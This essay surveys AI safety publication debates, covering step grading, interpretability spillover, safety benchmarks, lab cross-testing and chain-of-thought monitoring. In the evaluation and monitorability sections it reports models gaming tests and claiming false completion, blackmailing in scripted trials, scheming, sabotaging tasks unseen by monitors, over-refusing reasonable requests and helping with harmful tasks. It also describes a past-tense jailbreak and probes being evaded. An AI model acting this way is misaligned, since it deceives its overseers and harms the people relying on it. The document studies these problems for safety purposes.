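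Other researchers have applied step grading to new subjects. *PRO-Step* uses it for systems that look up documents while they reason. *BioPRM* (2026) uses it to check biological laboratory protocols and cites similar work in science and medicine. These projects mainly aim for more reliable answers, which may prevent some accidents but is a different benefit from the one OpenAI emphasised. Step graders also have trouble outside the material they learned from. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that they usually fail on mathematics harder than the two standard problem sets, and do worse there than an ordinary language model prompted to look for errors.

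### Why DeepSeek rejected step grades

DeepSeek could have used process supervision. Peiyi Wang, the first author of Math-Shepherd, is one of two researchers whom *DeepSeek-R1* credits with showing that outcome rewards alone lead a model to produce long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, by rewarding a correct final answer and the correct format, with equal weight. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they graded outcomes or steps, because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and expensive to retrain.

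Other groups have had similar experiences. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained directly on the output of step graders learn to exploit quirks in the graders without reasoning any better. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many ways of rewarding steps, including AI judges and fixed rules, on three sizes of model and two datasets. None of them worked. A plausible reward was hard to design, and one that suited linear algebra did not suit logic. These failures do not contradict Lightman and colleagues, who used a step grader only to choose among finished solutions. Training against the grader gives a model thousands of chances to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's summarisers had similarly learned to write worse summaries that their reward model scored highly.

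Outcome rewards have since become the usual choice for reasoning tasks with answers that a program can check. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) attributes this to their low cost and high reliability. Some research still checks individual steps, but more mechanically. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for instance, replaces the learned grader with a program that tests whether each operation returns the kind of result it should. This check is much harder to fool, but it covers only what a program can verify.

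OpenAI's publication therefore probably did little, at least directly, to speed up DeepSeek's reasoning models. Those models did not gain the safety benefit either, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with no constraints on the content of its reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for reasoning in a single language, at a slight loss of performance, but did so because users found mixed languages hard to read. The research community gained more from the publication, which provided a large public dataset and led to further work on making models more accurate.

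Lightman and Kosaraju went on to work on o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. OpenAI has described o1's training only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company trained it with step-by-step grading or tried the method and dropped it, as DeepSeek did.

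## Interpretability research and the debate over what to publish

Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network to find out how it computes its answers, whereas step-by-step grading checks the reasoning a model writes down. Training sets billions of numbers in the network, and a developer can read them all without knowing what they do. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the network's internal activity. For example, they may train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity and estimates whether a statement the network is producing is false. A sparse autoencoder splits the activity into many separate features, some of which match ideas a person would recognise. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers go further and try to work out, part by part, how the network produces a result.

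Interpretability tools might one day reveal deceptive alignment, which RLHF cannot do. But understanding how a model works also helps engineers improve it. RLHF's spillover into capabilities was visible in a commercial product, while any spillover from interpretability would spread through ideas, which are much harder to trace.

### Reasons for and against publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, argue that no general answer exists, because the decision depends on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. Their case for publishing is that alignment is difficult and probably needs many people building on one another's results. Publication also lets newcomers join and brings criticism that improves the work. Interpretability suits academic journals and conferences better than most safety research because it is less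 speculative.

They see several ways interpretability research could speed up AI. A researcher might stumble on a better design, though they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. Capability researchers might take an idea from an interpretability paper. Interpretability tools might shorten trial and error, for instance by showing an engineer whether a model has learned a concept yet. They also worry about what they call leaking the alignment test set. If everyone knows how researchers detect deception, companies may train against those detectors and produce models that pass without being honest.

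The two concede that interpretability had done little for capabilities by 2023, but they don't find this very reassuring. They expect its usefulness for capabilities to grow in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, so the small effect so far may only show that the tools were still poor. They also think a few findings will account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, which makes five harmless papers weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless. If one paper in 100 did serious harm, five in a row would still be harmless 95 per cent of the time.

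In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about one alleged spillover, one commenter argued that interpretability research is harmful overall. Improving capabilities is easier than alignment and far more people work on it, the commenter reasoned, so capabilities researchers will gain more from any new insight. Another replied that this doesn't follow. If capabilities are easy to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way adds little, whereas a workable approach to a problem that has none could be worth a great deal. The reply is sound, but it supports interpretability research only if that research would provide such an approach, and the commenter declined to say whether it would.

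### The example of induction heads

The usual example starts with Anthropic's 2022 research on induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

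In December of that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to improve an alternative to attention, the component that lets today's language models compare every word with every other. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons attention makes. State space models, which carry a running summary forward, need only slightly more than twice the work, but they were worse at language. Fu and colleagues tested why, using two artificial tasks. In one, based on induction heads, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a marker earlier in the sequence. Attention scored 100 per cent, while two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 per cent, and guessing would have scored 5 per cent. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, which can store a symbol after a particular event and compare symbols across the sequence, and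 it also scored 100 per cent.

The gain carried over to ordinary text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of the older state space models and 20.6 for a standard model with attention.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) developed the approach further in *Hyena Hierarchy* and described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At 335 million parameters, their model matched the quality of one with attention while using 20 per cent less computing power in training. Its core operation ran about 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only twice as fast at 8,000.

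The link is real, and the researchers acknowledged it, but how much the research on induction heads contributed is less clear. The version of H3 that beat attention was a hybrid with two attention layers, and it scored 19.6. A similar hybrid built from one of the older state space layers, which had failed the induction task, scored 19.8, so the redesigned layer improved the score by only 0.2 points in the model people would most want to use. Fu and colleagues also needed a faster algorithm for running these layers on modern chips, and that algorithm did not come from interpretability research. They were already investigating why state space models lagged behind, so they might have found the recall problem another way.

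*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that the two papers would probably not shorten the time to advanced AI by much. A commenter who had discussed the question with Hobbhahn wrote that earlier capability papers had also credited interpretability, but that none, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to state-of-the-art models. These 2023 assessments leave open whether H3 influenced later models that mix attention with state space layers.

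The verdict also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention, including its tendency to focus on a few uninformative words, with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Much of that study was informal analysis by people trying to build better models, and a safety researcher's decision about whether to publish would not have influenced it. The essay also calls for more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, the path that worried Hobbhahn and Chan.

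### Interpretability as a training tool

In 2025 and 2026, some researchers were using interpretability to change how they trained models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that passes its internal activity through a sparse autoencoder before producing a score. A developer can then see which features raised the score and adjust their weights. If the model favoured long answers, for instance, the developer might find a feature for length and turn it down. The paper reports that this design also outperformed conventional reward models on a range of alignment tasks, so its alignment tax may be negative.

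*Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, described training a model against a probe. The probe checks the model's internal activity for signs that a claim is false, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when those signs are absent. This avoids paying for an outside judge to check each claim. Goodfire reports fewer hallucinations (invented facts) "without off-target effects". More broadly, it wants to predict what a model would learn from each piece of training data and intervene before it learns the wrong thing, an approach it calls intentional design. These methods would be useful for safety, but they would be just as useful to a company that wanted better products, because customers would notice a drop in invented facts.

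Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* also raise a safety objection to this work that is unrelated to speed. They argue that training a model against an interpretability technique eventually ruins the technique. If a model is rewarded whenever a probe finds no sign of falsehood, it can learn either to be more accurate or to move the signal somewhere the probe does not read. In the second case, the probe misses falsehoods and the developer loses a way of checking for them. Goodfire says that it knows about this risk and that its probe still worked as a monitor after training. Outside groups would need to confirm this, especially for models under stronger training pressure. One commenter partly defended the general idea of training on interpretability, comparing it to the innate reactions that make people feel compassion, but did not take a position on Goodfire itself.

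If the critics are right, sharing the method could do harm even if it added no capability. Rivals would adopt it because it improves their products, and by using it, each would weaken one of the few tools that might detect a deceptive model.

Other results suggest that the tools remain limited. Researchers often estimate a component's importance from how much it adds directly to the final score, which takes much less computation than altering the component and measuring the effect. According to *reward-lens* (2026), this estimate failed to predict the effect of real alterations in two production reward models, so a developer who relied on it could easily edit the wrong part. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's features while it trained on mathematics problems. The features that grew with the reward were mostly for paragraph breaks, formatting and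 boundaries between reasoning steps, and one paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. Tracking features this way could warn a developer that training is teaching surface habits, but it falls far short of revealing the model's aims.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

Arguments about spillover rest largely on guesses. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace some of these guesses with measurements. They asked which safety benchmarks make it easy to present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

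They first gave each model a single capability score. They took 26 chat models, collected their results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that best separates the models from one another:

$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

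Here *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s standardised result on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This single score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a fairly large model, scored 4.85, and a small version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56.

Next they ranked the models by capability and again by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

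$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 80 per cent. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

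| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Ethics, knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethics, behaviour | MACHIAVELLI (harmful and power-seeking choices in games) | −49.9% |
| Ethics, behaviour | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −66.8% |
| Social bias | Three benchmarks | −37.3% to 33.2% |
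| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness, older tests | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% to 81.5% |
| Robustness, jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −87.5% to −81.1% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. For example, they knew more that could help someone build a weapon, and they agreed with users more readily. About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues conclude that a company could improve its results on these simply by training a larger model, and that arguments about what a benchmark should measure are a poor guide to what it does measure. The Brier score, a common measure of how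 well a model judges its own certainty, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy because its formula also rewards correct answers, which the RMS calibration error does not.

These figures show whether capable models tend to do well on a test, but not whether a safety method makes models more capable. Suppose a new method adds ten points to the safety score of each of the five models in the example and changes nothing else. The models' ranks stay the same, so the correlation is still 80 per cent, although the method has no spillover. Conversely, a company might improve its score on a bias test, which has a low correlation with capability, by training on a huge new collection of text that also teaches the model mathematics.

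This matters for scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. The two benchmarks in the table are difficult question-and-answer tests. In an oversight experiment, researchers use such questions to see whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it out of a model that does, for instance by watching two models debate. Better models naturally answer more of the questions correctly, so the correlation of 77.7 per cent reflects the questions and is little evidence about debate. Ren and colleagues reply that methods developed on these datasets tend to be repackaged ways of getting better answers. That fairly describes how other researchers used step-by-step grading, but it is a claim about research practice and needs its own evidence.

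A direct test would apply the method to a copy of a model and compare the two on safety and capability, as OpenAI did when it found that InstructGPT had lost ground in reading comprehension and translation. Ren and colleagues note that such comparisons are common in some areas, but they think the norm breaks down once a benchmark becomes popular, because the easiest way to raise the score is then to build a more capable model. They may be right about the incentives, but even a clean comparison would miss a case like H3, where someone else used the idea to build a different system. Their study also leaves out interpretability, for which there were no well-established benchmarks.

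Later work makes it even harder to treat safety as one quantity. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four tests of agent safety. One test asks models to judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Its correlation with a standard knowledge test was 0.71 when they counted accuracy on both safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones. The second figure had been 0.85 with their first nine models. A model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five real models on the test's headline score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and finds that eight safety benchmarks reflect three separate abilities. Two of these, strictness in refusing requests and truthfulness, are almost unrelated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those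 for the same capability rank models similarly, while those for the same safety concept do not. It cautions that this may reflect the complexity of safety and does not necessarily mean the tests are bad.

A developer therefore can't tell from any one of these scores what fraction of a rival's risk a method removes (*c* in the worked example).

### Rules for deciding what to publish

If nobody can measure the spillover in advance, the simplest rule is to publish alignment work and keep capability work private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes this for governments, on the grounds that alignment methods do not help anyone train bigger models, so publishing them gives up no strategic advantage. In response to the objection that RLHF improved both alignment and capabilities, the paper places methods on a spectrum. It recommends publishing methods with little spillover in full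 and mixed methods without the details that matter for capabilities. Where those details cannot be removed, it recommends that developers accept a small loss.

The rule works well for easy cases, but it assumes that somebody can sort the cases. The post lists interpretability tools among the nearly pure safety methods, while Hobbhahn and Chan would want to examine them more closely. The rule also gives companies a reason to mislabel their work. A company could publish capability research under a safety heading to improve its image, or call a safety method a capability secret to avoid sharing it. The post proposes that an independent authority, something like the American standards agency NIST, decide what counts as safety research.

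Hobbhahn and Chan prefer to review each result before deciding how widely to share it. They would first share work with a high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people, and make the rest public. They consider a new insight into how networks function riskier than a probe, and see almost no risk in another example of a known mechanism. They also see options between a private document and a major conference, such as a forum whose readers mostly care about alignment.

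A rough calculation shows how much review could help. Suppose researchers produce 100 interpretability results, and publishing each one lowers the joint risk by 0.05 percentage points. One of them also speeds up the whole field by six months, which adds three points at the worked example's rate of half a point a month. Publishing everything lowers the risk by two points. If reviewers spot the harmful result and release the other 99, the risk falls by almost five points. If they have only an even chance of spotting it, the expected fall is about 3.5 points. Withholding everything leaves the risk unchanged, so it beats publishing everything only if the harmful result would speed up the field by more than ten months.

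The numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute depends on the rare bad case and on whether reviewers would recognise it. Induction heads are not an encouraging precedent, because the finding was about how existing models work, and a reviewer in early 2022 would have had to foresee that someone would turn it into a test for a different kind of model.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of several people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, would withhold interpretability research by default. If he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared freely with each other, published nothing outside, and promised not to use their results for capabilities until people understood intelligence much better. A commenter on the post took a similar view, and thought Anthropic's research on how attention models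 work was excellent but that publishing it had been harmful. When asked how a closed circle would work beyond a single organisation, the commenter had no good answer, particularly for independent researchers, but suggested a website where authors choose their readers, perhaps with a legal promise not to use the work for capabilities.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion the post also includes, thinks heavy secrecy would do more harm than the leaks it prevented, because the field is small, needs academics and is not yet good at interpreting models. He would ask only whether a result directly helps a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thinks choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish, since most work that would do direct harm if published was not worth doing. Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 review of RLHF's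 flaws, agrees that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish. He adds that many techniques make networks easier to understand but worse at their tasks, which is a reason to publish them.

Another possibility is for a trusted intermediary to see the full result and decide which details are safe to pass on. When a commenter on the 2025 post about closed-door safety research asked about work with both uses, the post's author suggested this. The intermediary would need to know roughly what each company already has to judge what would be new to it. Companies would then have to trust an outsider with the information they most want to protect.

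### Why labs hold safety research back

That 2025 post is mainly about commercial reasons for secrecy, though its author thinks most unpublished work probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write up a minor result. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished. Two senior Anthropic researchers told the author that staff there are largely free to publish, weighing a result's value against the effort and the commercial loss. For comparison, the post cites research by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that companies developing self-driving cars keep crash data to themselves partly because they regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

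The most direct reply came from a commenter, who wrote that scalable oversight makes up a large share of safety research at the labs and is quite useful for capabilities, so labs would not want to publish it by default. The post's author agreed that such work is hard to handle. The commenter's claim is plausible because better supervision of difficult tasks also produces better training signals for them. But nobody in the exchange showed how large the share is, and, as explained above, it can't be estimated from the benchmark correlations.

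According to former researchers who spoke to the *Financial Times*, Google DeepMind became especially cautious about publishing papers that might help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Concern about spreading capabilities could explain the first kind of caution, but hardly the second. OpenAI, however, released its step-by-step labels in 2023, so it evidently did not consider the method's usefulness for capabilities enough reason to withhold the data.

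A company may withhold a method to avoid speeding up AI capabilities across the field or to protect its commercial lead. These motives overlap, because a method that helps rivals is a commercial loss for the company. How the company uses the method should show which motive it has. If it trains its next product with the method but doesn't publish it, it is protecting its lead, even if it says it is worried about speeding up the whole field.

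## What competing labs already exchange

Rival labs already share some safety work, and what they share is better evidence of their willingness to share than their public statements are. A draft report that a researcher posted online in early 2024 gives a rough idea of what to expect. It rates nine safety practices by how easily labs could cooperate on them, how much cooperation would improve safety, and how much harm it might do.

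| Practice | Ease of cooperating | Gain in safety | Risk from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Easy | Moderate | Low |
| Evaluations of models | Hard | High | High |
| Red teaming (trying to provoke harmful outputs) | Medium | High | Low |
| Third-party audits | Easy | Low | Low |
| Alignment techniques | Hard | High | High |
| Information security | Hard | High | Low |
| Incident reporting | Medium | Moderate | High |
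| Splitting sensitive duties among staff | Medium | Moderate | Low |
| Background checks | Easy | Low | Low |

Alignment techniques and evaluations are both rated hard to cooperate on, very useful and risky. The author worried that an evaluation might alert a lab to a dangerous but marketable ability, and that advances in alignment would be hard to separate from the capability growth that followed. Companies might also keep an alignment finding to themselves if it put them ahead. The author advised labs to publish the low-risk practices and to share the riskier ones directly or within a small industry body. These ratings are one person's impressions and aren't entirely consistent. The draft's summary lists cybersecurity among the riskier practices and incident reporting among the safer ones, but the table has them the other way round.

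Since then, labs have tested each other's models, set up a channel for security warnings, and published a joint appeal about how to train reasoning models. All three efforts are well documented publicly, and none is known to have passed a training method from one company to another.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models. They exchanged results privately to avoid misunderstandings and published separate reports on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic took part because companies publish much of their work on alignment testing late or not at all, so each lab can miss things that another would have caught.

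Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other little more access than an ordinary customer gets. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's public API, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests. Neither shared model parameters, training data or an unreleased model, and GPT-5 came out after the testing ended. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out the tests that depend on that reasoning. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's reasoning and quoted from it.

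In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained only to be helpful invented a situation, played the user, and tried over many turns to draw bad behaviour out of the model being tested. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, nearly always without being told which model had been tested. The scores combined about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. All started from 250 instructions that Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary, so the absolute scores mean little, but clear gaps between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour.

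They found worrying behaviour in every model but judged none "egregiously misaligned". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful tasks, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and usually needed only a simple, direct request. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 played an adviser to a wealth management firm. It proposed moving a 68-year-old widow who needed steady income into risky products that would raise the firm's annual fees from about 0.97 per cent of her money to around 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more.

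OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most of these tests. But it was the most likely to refuse reasonable requests, scoring high for over-refusal in about 4 per cent of conversations, against less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate set of scripted scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of trials and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so those rates are not fairly comparable with the other models' results.

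OpenAI (2025) mainly tested whether Claude obeyed the right instructions and told the truth. In one test, the researchers hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick it into revealing the password. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models were also the best at following a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them.

The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Rephrasing a question in the past tense was one of the more effective tricks against Claude, which might refuse to explain how to promote racism but still describe how people used to do it. When the researchers read the apparent failures, they concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader accounted for most of the gap.

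The companies' models differed most in how they handled uncertainty. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 refused far less often. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more facts. On a second test, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the difference was mainly that o3 answered more often.

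OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model pursues an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. In one of 13 simulated jobs, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a situation where the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates of scheming, and there was almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

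These numbers don't rank the companies reliably, because each tester designed its tools around its own models. Anthropic's auditor wrote its instructions for using tools in a plain-text format tuned to Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of transcripts. In another Anthropic test, the Claude models were much better at sabotaging a task without a monitor noticing. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's scheming tests were instead biased against its own models, because it had developed most of the scenarios to trip up its smaller reasoning models.

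Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models were more useful for finding problems than for fixing them. Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help with dangerous requests, but its report does not explain how it had trained Claude to be more resistant. OpenAI described how often Claude refused factual questions, but did not publish a method for training a model to answer more of them. The exchange therefore spread almost no capabilities. It probably also produced almost no direct gain in safety, because the companies were already working on most of the problems the tests found.

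OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the reports came out. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in its next model, Claude Opus 4.1. Both companies said they had learned from the exercise, but neither credited the other's tests with a specific improvement in a model.

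Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. They think published test materials will reach more developers. Anthropic was releasing its sabotage test, SHADE-Arena, along with its blackmail scenarios and its auditing agent, but it did not name any rival that had adopted them.

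There is better evidence that labs use tests from outside the largest companies. OpenAI based its jailbreak test on StrongREJECT, a published benchmark, and its password test on a paper by Toyer and colleagues. It designed the scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2023 argument about publishing interpretability research, also helped arrange Anthropic's side of the exercise. An outside group like Apollo can take what it learns at one lab to the next without either lab having to adopt a competitor's product.

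### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six were still the only members in June 2026. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) sets out three categories:

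- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a new jailbreak or a way of poisoning training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, including details of who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone to develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

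The list does not include training methods. The agreement is voluntary, so members have no duty to tell each other when they find a better way to make a model honest or when they find a jailbreak.

The members chose the information they lose the least by sharing. The past-tense trick worked on models from both companies in OpenAI's tests, so a warning about it would have helped both without teaching either how to build a better model. The Forum had already tried this kind of sharing before the agreement, when it arranged for Anthropic to brief researchers at other member firms on jailbreaks Anthropic had published. Information about capabilities of concern is more sensitive because it can show a company how far behind it is.

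The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". They had also used the agreement to prepare guidance on how models should respond to biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes, along with data for testing those responses. The protocols might include something close to an alignment technique, but the Forum did not describe them. It also gave no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it, so the evidence that the channel works is the members' own word.

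The Frontier Model Forum's published work follows the same pattern. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs up to July 2026, mostly about testing, risk thresholds and security. None is explicitly about training better-behaved models. The closest title is a June 2025 technical report, *Frontier Mitigations*.

The best-known use of the channel in 2026 has a more obvious commercial motive. In April, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a model on a stronger one's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's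 answers to its training data.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), distillation can reproduce a model's core abilities without necessarily reproducing its safety measures. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, adds in his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that once someone releases a distilled model openly, criminals can use it without worrying about safeguards. If that is right, cooperation against copying lowers the risk from careless developers by keeping them weaker for longer.

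But the companies would want to stop rivals from copying their models even if copying were harmless. American officials estimate that it costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source in the Hindustan Times article. Sharing evidence about copiers also doesn't make the copiers' own systems safer. In the worked example, it limits the rival's relative gain but leaves *c*, the fraction by which a method cuts the rival's risk, at zero.

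The Forum's limited membership also reduces its effect on the least careful developers. xAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese company. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Its director also wants clearer guidance on what members may tell one another under competition law. Jailbreak warnings would be easy to share with outsiders, since they protect the outsiders' customers without helping them compete. Members would presumably be slower to share information with a company they suspect of copying them.

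### The appeal to keep reasoning readable

Today's most capable models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second AI system can read these steps for signs of trouble. In testing, OpenAI gave o3 an impossible programming task, sorting a million numbers in under a millisecond. The model's reasoning was garbled in places but included a plan to write its own tests so that they would pass. The model then claimed to have finished the job, and someone who read only its final answer could have missed the plan.

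The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) credits monitoring of models' written reasoning with several discoveries, including reward hacking and scheming. Monitoring works best against harms that require complicated reasoning, because current models cannot reason at length without writing it down. A harmful act that takes little thought may leave no trace in the written reasoning. Models also differ in how openly they reason about deception. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it went on to deceive.

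In July 2025, researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It asks developers to invest in reading models' reasoning and to consider how their development decisions will affect whether people can still read it. The endorsers include Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, who led its tests of OpenAI's models, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. In their announcement, the researchers wrote that they hoped to extend the period in which models reason in English, so that safety researchers could practise on capable systems "at an easier difficulty".

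This advice is almost ideal to share because a rival can learn it for free and knowing it doesn't make anyone's model more capable. In the worked example, the number of months lost, *m*, is zero, so telling a rival lowers the risk if there is any chance the rival will listen. The size of the reduction depends on that chance.

Following the advice may require a developer to do less of a kind of training that improves its product. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by the paper's lead author, the first reason to expect readability to decline is that large amounts of reinforcement learning may cause a model's reasoning to drift away from ordinary English. Some models already use words in odd ways, although it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring. Developers may also train the reasoning to look good, and research at OpenAI found that rewarding a model for satisfying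 a monitor makes the monitor less reliable. Critics raised the same worry about Goodfire's probe.

There is a little evidence on how much developers give up to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in a single language slightly reduced R1's performance. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, which takes more computing power.

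Suppose that three companies could each save $200 million a year by letting their models reason in an efficient shorthand that people cannot follow. Each company that keeps its models' reasoning readable provides a safety benefit worth $90 million to each of the three. If all three do so, each gains $270 million in safety and gives up $200 million in savings, leaving it $70 million better off. But a company that does so alone gives up $200 million and gains only $90 million. If the other two keep their models readable, the third can switch to shorthand and still receive $180 million in safety benefits from them. All three could therefore agree with the joint paper and still switch to shorthand.

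Companies have made few firm commitments. The joint paper represents its authors' views, not necessarily those of their employers. The Forum's brief recommends monitoring as one layer of defence but does not bind the members. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers give outsiders access to models' reasoning and publish four measurements. These cover how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing, how often a monitor detects bad behaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitor. The paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed the full set.

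Outsiders therefore have trouble checking whether a company is following the advice. OpenAI's evaluation compared its own models with three others that reveal their full reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models from Chinese developers. It found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and a monitor that saw only actions and final answers did far worse than one that could read the reasoning. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, look to policy to preserve monitorability, which suggests they do not expect developers to preserve it on their own.

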